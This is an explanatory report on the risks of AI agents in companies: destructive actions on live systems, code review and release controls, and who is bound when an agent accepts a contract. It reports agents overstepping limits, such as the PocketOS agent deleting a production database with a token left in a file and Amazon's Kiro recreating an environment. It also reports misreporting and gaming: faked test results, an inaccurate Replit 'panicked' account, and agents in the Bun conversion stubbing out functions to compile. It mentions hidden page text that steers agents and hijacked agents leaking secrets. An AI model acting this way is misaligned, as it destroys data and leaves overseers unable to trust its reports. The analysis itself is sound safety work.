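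Instructions are still useful because they can set limits that an access token can't, such as "Do not install a patch that could seriously disrupt customers". But an organisation that would be badly hurt by a particular action should not rely on an instruction to prevent it.

Enforced limits also have gaps, because they cover only the actions somebody thought of and the credentials somebody knows about. PocketOS could have given its agent a token limited to staging and still lost the database, because the agent used a different token that someone had left in a file.

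### What the "confession" is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent's reply, the most widely quoted part of the affair, said that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this as an admission on the record.

The agent's confession is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes anything else, by producing likely text to follow the conversation so far. That conversation presumably contained the rules, the command and a question from an upset user, so a different model that had deleted nothing could probably write much the same confession from the same transcript. The confession may still be right about the cause.

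Some of the agent's claims are easy to check, since a log of its tool calls would show whether it opened Railway's documentation before the deletion. But nobody can tell from any log whether it "guessed" that the volume belonged to staging, or whether that idea first appeared when Crane asked for an explanation.

The agent's claim that it broke the rule it quoted looks wrong. The rule prohibits destructive *git* commands, git being the tool that programmers use to track versions of their code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, though it clearly went against the spirit of the rule. At Replit, the agent that said it had "panicked" was also wrong about whether the data could be restored, which is a good reason to distrust the rest of its account.

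An experiment would give much better evidence. Engineers could rebuild the situation with dummy data, run the agent a few hundred times, and change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the rule, the credential error or the presence of the token. If the deletions stopped when the credential error was removed, that would suggest the error was a cause. The repairs don't depend on knowing the cause. A delay on deletions works equally well whether the agent guessed, misread an identifier or failed in a way nobody has identified.

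### What collections of incidents can show

Sometimes it isn't clear that an agent was involved. When a Swedish television show's edit was reported lost in October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production company's server. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the broadcaster, TV4, first denied that an agent had acted independently, then, after an investigation, attributed the loss to "the human factor" and not AI. TV4 has kept the details private. The two accounts could be compatible if an employee gave an agent too much access, although TV4's wording suggests otherwise.

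*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) is the largest collection of such cases. The researchers work for Cyera, which sells data security software, including a product called Agent Guardian, so the company benefits if readers conclude that agents are dangerous. The cases may still be true, but Cyera's interest is a reason to look closely at how the researchers chose them.

They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, security news, research and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out the relevant ones and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, they say, an autonomous system harmed an organisation with no attacker involved.

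The collection is useful for showing what kinds of things go wrong. It includes 65 cases of deleted data or code, mostly involving coding agents that ran without a confirmation step, and 23 cases of what the researchers call silent integrity failure, such as invented records or faked test results. Deletions get more publicity, but silent failures may be worse for a business because nobody knows there is anything to restore.

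The totals are less reliable. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. Perhaps some cases appear in more than one category, but the researchers don't say so. Elsewhere they describe the 188 as cases that involved corporate production environments. Their examples range from an outage at Amazon linked to its coding agent Kiro to a single user's report of a wiped Windows drive and a customer database left open to the public.

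Errors in early reports also survive in such collections. More than a month after Railway restored the data, Halamish and Tokarev still wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost some of it. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, records "significant data loss". The entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, is based on press articles. Several such entries can look like independent confirmation when they all go back to one post on X.

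A list of this kind can't give a failure rate, because nobody publishes how often agents change live systems without trouble. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. If the use of agents grew faster than the number of incidents, the average job became safer. Changes in reporting also affect the count. Halamish and Tokarev believe that companies hide many cases, which is plausible, since a firm that quietly restores a backup has no reason to announce it. But a story like Crane's, with millions of views, may encourage others to publish theirs.

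The lists also don't show whether people would do better. Railway claims in its changelog that a human hesitates before a bad command and an agent doesn't. Six days later, Railway customer muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* having accidentally replaced a production volume, and asked whether any copy survived. Databases of AI incidents don't include human mistakes like this one, and the news doesn't cover them.

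A fair comparison would need people and agents doing similar work with similar access. Hosting companies may be in the best position to attempt one, now that deletions can be reversed. They could count the deletions made by people and by agents, and compare the share of each that customers undid within 48 hours. They would first need a way to tell the two apart, because an agent using someone's token looks just like that person.

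## What stands between code written by an agent and its release?

The agents at Replit and PocketOS sent commands straight to live systems. Code usually takes a longer route, on which tests or people can stop it before customers use it. Suppose the online shop's agent has fixed the bug in the discount codes. The agent saves its edit as a commit, which is a recorded change to the code, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge that change into the main copy. At a typical company the change then passes through these stages:

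| Stage | What happens | Must a person act? | What a person can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request | The agent proposes the change | No | A description, often by the agent, and the diff, which lists the lines added and removed |
| Automated tests | Software runs the new code and compares the results with the expected ones | Only if starting the tests needs permission | The diff beforehand, a list of passes and failures afterwards |
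| Review | Someone reads the diff and approves it or asks for changes | Only if the company requires a human approval | The diff, the test results and other reviewers' comments |
| Merge | The change joins the main copy | Often, though software can merge once the conditions are met | Whether the required tests and approvals are there |
| Deployment approval | Someone allows the new version into production | Only if the company has set up this step | A version number and a list of changes, less often the code |
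| Gradual rollout | The new version goes to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone | No | Error rates, response times and complaints |
| Rollback | The deployment service restores the previous version | Only if no automatic rule does it | The same figures, after some customers have met the fault |

A company can fully automate every stage. At some companies, merging the code also starts its release, so the review is the last time anyone reads the code before customers use it.

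### Whose approval counts

Many companies apply separation of duties, the rule that whoever prepares a change may not approve it, and some regulated firms have to. A second person may notice a mistake the author missed, and a dishonest employee cannot release harmful code alone.

Agents make it easy to follow this rule in form only. A developer asks an agent for a fix, the agent writes it, and the developer approves it. The author and the approver are different, but only one person has looked at the code. The developer is fairly independent of the code, since they didn't write it and may well spot a slip in it, but they aren't independent of the request. If they wrongly believe that customers may combine two discounts, the agent will probably build that, and they will approve it because it does what they asked. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes earlier research which found that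 many pull requests written by AI received no review, and that people often steered the agent instead of reviewing its code independently.

GitHub, a site where many companies store and review code, limits whose approval counts for changes written by its own coding agent, Copilot. *Review output from Copilot* says that when Copilot requests a person's review, that person's approval won't count toward the number a project requires, and another reviewer must approve. An earlier version of the page made clear that this person is the one who asked for the change. The rule has no effect in a project that requires no approvals.

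Since September 2026, the other reviewer may not have to be a person. GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the required number. The feature is in preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and the approval lapses if new commits arrive. The announcement doesn't mention whether Copilot may approve changes it wrote. If it may, and the project requires only one approval, a developer could ask Copilot for a change and merge it without anyone else seeing it.

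GitHub also asks for permission at an earlier stage. Projects use automated scripts, called workflows, to run tests and other jobs. When Copilot pushes a change, the workflows wait by default until someone clicks "Approve and run workflows". Even a test can be risky, because testing code means running it, and a workflow may have access to passwords and tokens. A hijacked agent could write a "test" that copies them to an attacker. The wait also slows down work, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes an option that lets administrators turn it off. GitHub warns in its settings guide that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the project.

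As a last check before production, a company using GitHub can name required reviewers for a deployment environment (a destination such as staging or production). A job that deploys there waits until one of them approves. A separate option prevents whoever started the deployment from approving it. But if an agent starts the deployment under its own account, the developer who instructed the agent may still be able to approve it.

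### What happened at Amazon

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working for some customers. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, as summarised by The Decoder, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". They said the interruption lasted 13 hours.

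Amazon disputes the cause and scale of the disruption. It blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and argues that the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. According to Amazon, the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for analysing AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted. It also calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS event "entirely false".

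The two accounts of the cause are compatible. Amazon doesn't deny in its reply that Kiro made the change, and overly broad access would allow an agent to delete an environment. Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review for production access, among other safeguards. This suggests that some engineers could previously reach production without a second person's approval.

The press later reported a stricter rule for Amazon's shopping site rather than AWS. The site had several outages in March 2026, one of which stopped customers from checking out. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported, again from the Financial Times, that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon denied introducing any new approval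 requirements for engineers working with AI tools. She also cites an internal note, obtained by CNBC, that promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon has confirmed the peer review that followed the Kiro incident but not the senior sign-off.

In its second public statement, Amazon said that only one of the shopping incidents involved AI tools. Roytburg quotes the company's explanation that an engineer followed bad advice, which an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If that is right, a sign-off rule for code written by AI would not have covered the incident, because AI hadn't written the code.

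### More changes than reviewers

A second reviewer is only useful if they have time to read the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of these pull requests as AI-authored.

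The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. About half of all pull requests received a human approval with no comment, both before and after the change. Some of those approvers may have read the code carefully.

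Given these shares and the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, while the number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds. So people reviewed more code than before but fell far behind the agents. Among pull requests with a commented review, the slowest tenth took more than about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 hours before the surge. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review, and late in the study it began approving some automatically.

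This is one company, with unlimited spending on AI tools and an unusually strong push to use them. The evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. For people who operate fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so some of the missing review predates agents.

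Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that teams adopt AI review because they have too many pull requests, but the paper's survey doesn't show that it solves the problem. Of the developers surveyed, 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their own review, so a human approval may already depend on an AI model's description of the code.

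### What a flat revert rate shows

At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests by the end of the study period. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that never merged rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality, because a lenient reviewer approves more changes.

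The revert rate is better evidence because it reflects what happened after the merge. If thinner review had let through much more broken code, engineers would probably have had to revert a larger share of merged code. It is reasonable to take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, as He and colleagues do.

But the number of failures can grow even when their share is flat or falling. By April 2026, AI use had raised reverts per developer to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level and all pull requests to 1.8 times. A developer who used to open 100 pull requests, two of them reverts, would now open 180, of which 2.8 on average would be reverts. The share of reverts would fall from 2% to under 1.6%, but there would be 40% more bad changes to undo.

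A revert also requires someone to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change. If an agent can write a patch in minutes, engineers may patch more and revert less. Bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues can't tell whether the fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. They also checked whether developers had to fix AI-authored changes soon after merging them. Within a week of such a change, the developer responsible was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after other changes. The developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so most of the difference in bug fixes probably reflects busier developers. The test is coarse because it doesn't connect a fix to the code it repairs.

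Neither rate includes faults that nobody has found, such as a security weakness or a wrong tax rate. The data also omit outages, so a change that broke the service for an hour looks the same as one that worked, unless someone reverted it.

### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to convert it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports supervising the conversion of 535,496 lines in 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak. The resulting pull request added over a million lines. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the story, but he also documents what went wrong. Anthropic also says its developers migrated ten code packages in one month.

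At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read a million lines, which is roughly a working year. Sumner compared a lot of the old and new code by hand, but he mainly reviewed the process that produced it. For each change, at least two other copies of Claude looked for faults. They saw only the diff, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner checked that they were catching real discrepancies. When something went wrong repeatedly, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code himself. At one point the agents were getting code to compile by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments defending these workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

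The conversion also had an unusually good set of tests. Bun's existing tests make more than a million checks on each of the three platforms for which Sumner gives figures, and they didn't need rewriting for Rust. He reports that the agents skipped or deleted none of them, and he confirmed before merging that the tests were running. This check was worthwhile because an agent told to make every test pass can disable the ones that fail.

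By July, users and developers had found 19 new faults from the conversion, and the team had fixed them all. Two of them suggest what line-by-line reading could have added. In one, a line looked almost the same in both languages, but Rust leaves that instruction out of the version that users receive. Someone comparing the two files could easily have approved it. In the other, an agent had put in a value of 64 with a comment calling it a stand-in, and nobody replaced it, so projects with very many files crashed. A careful reader would probably have noticed that comment.

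Sumner instructed the agents, judged their work and merged it. Under GitHub's rule for Copilot, an approval from someone in that position wouldn't count. But he treated merging and releasing as separate decisions, and merged before he was confident enough to release. Claude Code began using the new Bun on 17 June, when Bun's latest full release was still the Zig version. Willison (2026) found the unreleased version number in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports this part of Sumner's account. Claude Code's users were thus trying out the new Bun before its general release, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed".

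This kind of review works well for a conversion because the old program defines what the new one should do. If the shop wants a new refund policy, however, someone has to decide what the right result is. An agent that writes both the code and its tests may build the same misunderstanding into both, in which case the tests will pass even though the code is wrong.

### Faults that rollback does not repair

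Human review can stop a change that works as written but nobody should release, though it is slow and reviewers miss things. Tests are easy to repeat on every change but catch only the faults that someone thought to test for.

A gradual rollout can reveal faults that nobody predicted, but only after they affect some customers. Suppose the shop's first 1% of customers place 100 orders. A bug that breaks one order in five would break about 20 of them, and an automatic rule could restore the old version within minutes. A bug that breaks one order in 1,000 has a 90% chance of breaking none of the 100, so the rollout would probably continue. The shop could wait for more orders before expanding the rollout, but that would also delay urgent security fixes.

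Automatic rollback is fast and doesn't need anyone awake, but it would not bring back customer accounts that a faulty release had deleted. It also can't restore data lost in a destructive migration, which changes how a database stores its data and deletes the originals. The shop's new version might combine the separate fields for street and house number into one, then delete the old fields. If it combines them wrongly, the correct addresses are lost, and the old code may not even run without the fields it needs. Engineers can avoid this by splitting the change into two releases. The first adds the new field and keeps the old ones up to date. The second, which is the only destructive one, deletes the old fields some weeks later, after someone has checked the data.

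Rolling back a change doesn't make a leaked secret safe again either. If an agent writes a password into the code and pushes it to a public project, the password stays in the project's history even if the next commit deletes it, and someone may already have copied it. The company has to cancel the password, issue a new one and find out whether anyone used the old one.

Software that customers install is also harder to withdraw than a website. Bun's developers can publish a corrected version, but the faulty one stays on a user's laptop until the user or an automatic update replaces it.

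People can't read every change, so it makes sense for them to read the ones that would be hardest to repair. Companies should decide in advance which pull requests may go without human review, according to He and colleagues. With GitHub's file limits, for example, an administrator could let Copilot approve changes to help pages but require a person for migrations, access settings and the workflow files, which GitHub tells reviewers to inspect with special care. An agent that could change the workflow files without review might remove the tests. File locations are only a rough guide to danger, though, because a line that writes customers' passwords to a log could be in almost any file.

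## Who is bound when an agent signs a contract?

A company can require a second reviewer for its code because it controls how that code is released. But a contract involves an outside party, who usually can't see the company's internal rules and has no duty to follow them.

Suppose the online shop pays $12,000 a year for software that forecasts demand. The shop authorises its agent to renew the subscription, provided the yearly price doesn't rise. The supplier's website offers one year for $12,000 or three years at $10,000 a year. The agent picks three years because the yearly price is lower, and ticks a box accepting new terms. These include an indemnity, under which the shop must cover the supplier's losses, without limit, if anyone sues over data the shop uploaded. The agent kept to its price limit, but the shop has apparently committed itself to $30,000 instead of $12,000 and taken on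 a risk that nobody there has read about.

Whether the shop must honour the deal depends on whether a contract can form without human review, who counts as having accepted it, and whether the law releases that party because of a mistake.

### Can a contract form if nobody reads it?

US law settled this question long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted in some form. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form one. UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can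 infer that agreement from their conduct. A supplier that takes renewals through a website would struggle to deny that it had agreed.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule with a condition. Under 15 U.S.C. 7001(h), the use of electronic agents is not by itself a reason to deny a contract legal effect, so long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The provision doesn't define when an action is attributable, which leaves the question to other law.

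UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed or intervened in its formation. The same rule applies to single steps, such as an automated system's rejection of an insurance claim. The law expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can respond differently to the same input, as AI models do.

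These rules remove only one objection to a contract. It can still fail because its terms are too vague or another law prohibits it. The guide to the model law adds that it can fail if the parties have agreed that a human must carry out a particular step. None of these problems applies to the shop's renewal, so a contract has very probably formed.

A model law has no force until a country enacts it, and there is little sign yet that any country has enacted this one. UNCITRAL's September 2025 overview of enactments (UNCITRAL, 2025) has no column for the new law, so it doesn't show whether any country has enacted it. The much older Model Law on Electronic Commerce had reached more than 90 countries by 2024. In May 2026, UNCITRAL (2026) outlined a plan to merge its electronic commerce texts, including the new law, into one text and called countries' uptake of them uneven. Slaw's *Commonwealth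 Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a template statute that should make it easier for Commonwealth countries to adopt the newer model laws. The EU is considering options that range from writing the UN text into its own legislation to publishing model contract terms, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the legal news service MLex.

### Whose act was it?

Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was "the act of the person", and any kind of evidence can be used to show this. The official comment treats an electronic agent as a tool, so its actions count as those of whoever uses it. The supplier could show that the acceptance came from the shop's account, that it was made after logging in with the shop's password, and that the shop had set up the agent to handle renewals.

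Under Article 7 of the UNCITRAL model law, any procedure the parties have agreed on for attributing a system's actions takes priority. They might agree, for instance, that only orders from a certain account count as the shop's. If they have no such procedure, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. To identify that person, a court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The action can be attributed to them even if they did not know about the individual step or the outcome was unexpected.

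The wording addresses a problem largely missing from earlier UNCITRAL texts, which were written on the assumption that the parties programmed or ran their own systems, or had someone do it for them. The shop, like most users of AI agents, relies on a model that another company built and operates. Under Article 7 the AI company doesn't become a party to the subscription merely because its model produced the acceptance. The shop may still have a claim against the AI company under the contract between them, which the model law doesn't affect.

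European courts can reach the same result through ordinary contract law. In a 2012 case about an automated flight booking, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the person who uses a computer system, not the system itself, makes the declaration.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a "legal attribution gap" remains because current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that permission was validly given. It proposes a register that ties each AI agent to an identified legal person.

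The gap looks small for the shop's renewal, because one company gave one agent access to its own account. It would be larger if the shop had hired a purchasing firm whose agent passed the job to another company's agent. The supplier might then have trouble finding out who had used which system, and for whom. The model law can attribute the acceptance to the purchasing firm, but the law of agency determines whether that firm could bind the shop.

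### Why software is not an agent in the legal sense

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. An estate agent or a purchasing manager can be one. The agent owes the principal duties such as loyalty and obedience, and can be sued for breaking them. Software cannot owe a duty or pay damages. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

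That affects what happens when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose the shop had told a junior employee to renew for one year and the employee had signed for three. The employee would have lacked actual authority, which depends on what the principal has told the agent, as the agent reasonably understands it. The supplier could still hold the shop to the deal if the employee had apparent authority, meaning that the supplier reasonably believed the employee could sign and that this belief came from something the shop had said or done, such as honouring the employee's earlier renewals. Otherwise, the shop would generally not be bound, though the supplier might be able to sue the employee.

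If the law treats the agent as a tool, the shop can't use the agent's lack of authority as a defence. The shop itself accepted the terms, through a tool that didn't do what the shop wanted. That is closer to pressing the wrong button than to having a disobedient employee, so the shop can end up worse off than it would under agency law.

Lawyers do argue from agency law by analogy. Davis Wright Tremaine distinguishes express authority, such as an instruction to buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each, from implied authority, which leaves the agent some discretion. The firm noted in October 2025 that courts had not yet applied these principles to autonomous AI. On this analogy, "renew the subscription" would probably cover another year on similar terms, and perhaps small changes in wording. A human assistant would be unlikely to read it as permission to accept an unlimited indemnity. But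 the supplier would reply that the shop gave the agent a working login and let it accept terms. A signed AP2 mandate could be evidence of what the shop had authorised.

Two cases often cited in this debate, one from the US and one from Canada, don't settle who is bound when an AI agent signs a contract. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), as Blycha and colleagues note, a US court let a claim proceed that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the vendor, not its software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It ordered the airline to compensate the customer for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that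 someone relies on. The tribunal did not decide whether a chatbot can commit a company to a contract.

In a 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales raised the more radical possibility of one day giving some AI systems legal personality, though it didn't recommend this. The shop or the supplier could then sue an AI agent, but that would do little for them unless the agent also had money or insurance.

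### Can the shop get out of the deal?

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo a mistake made when dealing with someone else's program, if the program offered no chance to prevent or correct it. A buyer who types 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page can use this rule if they report the error promptly and haven't benefited from the goods. The rule probably doesn't help a shop whose program makes the error, because no individual made it. For most other errors, section 10 says the ordinary law of mistake applies.

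Under that law, a US court may release one side from a contract if that side was mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake made a material difference, and that side didn't carry the risk of being wrong. The shop would also have to show either that the supplier caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. This would be difficult because courts normally hold people to terms they signed without reading, and a shop that lets software accept terms unread is in much the same position.

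The UNCITRAL model law includes an optional rule, Article 8, for countries that want specific protection against unexpected actions. It starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated systems do. The supplier loses the right to rely on the agent's acceptance only if both of these conditions hold:

- The shop could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The supplier knew, or ought to have known, that the shop did not expect it.

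The first condition may become harder to meet as agents' mistakes become better known. Blycha and colleagues, writing about liability for harm, argue that because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published, a company using agents ought to know this can happen. A supplier could make the same argument against the shop. The shop would answer that Article 8 concerns the particular action, and that nobody expects a renewal to end in an unlimited indemnity. The guide partly supports the shop, because it describes unexpected actions as ones where the party would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms.

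The second condition is probably the bigger obstacle. Some customers want three years at a discount, so the order looks normal to the supplier. The parties can also agree to exclude Article 8. If the terms that the agent accepted exclude it, the court will face a circular problem, because the shop will say that the agent's acceptance of the exclusion was itself unexpected.

### Whose knowledge counts when software trades with software?

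Perhaps no one at the supplier looked at the order either. The leading case on what a party "knows" in that situation is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that set prices automatically. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update a program that supplied many of the exchange's orders, and it stopped working properly. With few orders left, Quoine's systems wrongly flagged certain customers who had borrowed to trade as no longer having enough collateral. The systems then bought ether, a cryptocurrency, on those customers' behalf at whatever price was available. B2C2's software was offering to sell at about 10 bitcoin per ether, some 250 times the going rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether normally worth around 12.

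Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made completed orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades had never been valid, because the customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 knew or should have known it.

The mistake argument was hard to apply because nobody at B2C2 had been watching. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written the price of 10 bitcoin into the software as a fallback for when it lacked market data. The programs on both sides were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The majority therefore looked at what Boonen, as the programmer, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had known that only a mistaken buyer would accept such a price, and had meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had not. They also held that the customers had been mistaken about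 how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades. B2C2 won its contract claim by four votes to one.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. Because the price was 250 times the market price, he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong. His approach has a practical advantage for AI agents because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen what the software would do.

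The majority's test is hard to apply to an AI agent. The engineers who trained the model have never heard of the shop, and they couldn't have predicted which subscription the agent would choose. A court might look instead at the person who wrote the agent's instructions. While drafting its model law, UNCITRAL discussed a rule that would infer a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which the party used it. It left the question to judges, partly because countries' legal requirements vary so much.

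Neither approach would help the shop much. The person who designed the supplier's renewal page presumably hoped to sell longer contracts but had no reason to think that only a mistaken customer would want one. A reasonable supplier wouldn't be alarmed by the order either, because a three-year subscription with an indemnity is far less strange than ether at 250 times its price. The shop would have a much better case if the page contained hidden text telling AI agents to choose three years, because whoever wrote that text would know what mistake it was meant to cause.

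### Signing keys in the EU

Some contracts need more than a ticked box. The EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation sets rules for electronic signatures, which belong to natural persons, and electronic seals, which belong to organisations. A seal is evidence that a document came from the organisation and hasn't changed since.

An "advanced" signature must identify the signatory and reveal any later change to the document. The signatory must also be able, with a high level of confidence, to use the signing key "under his sole control". If a manager leaves a personal signing key where an agent can use it at any time, a supplier might be able to obtain the manager's signature by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The manager probably could not then be highly confident of sole control.

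An agent that chooses what to sign, and when, takes that decision away from the manager. This counts against the view that the agent is only a tool and that the manager signs with it as with a pen. EU law does permit remote signing, in which a service provider stores the key, so the manager can have sole control of a key without possessing it. But in remote signing the manager typically starts each signature, for example by entering a code on a phone. It is safer for the agent to prepare the document and for the key to remain locked until the manager confirms that document.

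Seals suit automation better than signatures because an advanced seal requires the organisation to have "control" over the key, rather than "sole control". A company could therefore let its systems seal routine documents, although it would still have to prevent a hijacked agent from sealing unauthorised ones. National law determines whether a sealed document also shows that the company agreed to the contract.

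A contract is normally still valid if its signature fails the test for an advanced signature. Under eIDAS, a court can't reject a signature solely because it is electronic or doesn't meet the highest standard. National laws generally let businesses buy subscriptions without any particular form, so the shop's tick in a box would usually be enough. The key matters more where national law requires a handwritten signature, because eIDAS guarantees equal treatment with handwriting only for a "qualified" signature, which is an advanced signature with additional certification.

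### What an approval requirement changes

Suppose the shop had a rule that a manager must approve any commitment longer than a year. For code, the shop's own deployment service could enforce such a rule, but when the agent accepts a contract, the supplier's website usually processes the acceptance, and it does not check the shop's rule. The shop has to block the acceptance before it is sent, for instance by giving the agent a login that can view renewal offers but not accept them. If the block works, no contract is formed.

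If the rule exists only in the agent's prompt or in a staff handbook, the agent may break it. The shop could discipline an employee who ignored the same rule, but it has no comparable remedy against software. The shop might have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, depending on their contract, or a complaint against whoever configured the agent badly.

A supplier that doesn't know about the rule can generally ignore it. A private limit on a person's authority doesn't defeat apparent authority, and the shop is still the user of a tool even if it has privately limited what the tool may do. The rule could also count against the shop under Article 8, because a ban on three-year terms suggests the shop had thought an agent might accept one. In reply, the shop would have to say it expected the agent to follow the rule.

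The position changes if the supplier knows about the limit. These are likely outcomes for the three-year renewal, not settled law:

| What the supplier knew | US law | UNCITRAL model law, with Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| It saw an ordinary renewal from the shop's account | The shop is probably bound | The shop is probably bound |
| It had agreed in an earlier contract that longer terms need a named manager's confirmation | The shop has a strong argument that it never accepted | The agreed procedure decides, so the acceptance probably isn't the shop's |
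| It had received a mandate limited to one year | The supplier can hardly claim a reasonable belief in wider authority | The supplier ought to have known that the shop didn't expect three years |
| It had hidden text on the page to make agents choose three years | The shop can argue mistake and probably fraud | The supplier knew, so the second condition holds |

An agreement in advance gives the shop the clearest protection, but the shop has to follow it too. If it pays for several longer renewals that no manager confirmed, the supplier may argue that confirmation is no longer required. Even after a single mistake, a court may find that the shop accepted the three-year term if it discovered the term and kept using the software for months without objecting.

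The shop can use a mandate to notify the supplier of the limit at renewal, so the two companies need no earlier contract. This works only if the supplier's system reads the mandate or the shop can prove that it arrived. Suppliers also have a reason to ask for a mandate, because one that allows a three-year renewal would make it much harder for the shop to deny the deal later.

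## What must an approval step contain to cover the action that is executed?

The shop's rule that a manager must approve any commitment longer than a year leaves a lot open. It doesn't identify the manager, for example, or settle whether an approval given on Monday still counts on Friday, after the supplier has edited the terms. A workable approval requirement has six parts, shown here for releases of the shop's order service:

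| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any release to the live order service |
| Approver | An engineer on the orders team who did not request the change |
| Display | The exact version, the lines changed, the test results and the version now running |
| Record | A signature made with the approver's own key |
| Duration | One release, within 30 minutes |
| Enforcement | The deployment service refuses any release without a valid approval |

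The parts of an approval step depend on each other. If the agent also holds a credential that lets it change the live service directly, it can bypass the display and the signature.

### Which actions should trigger a request?

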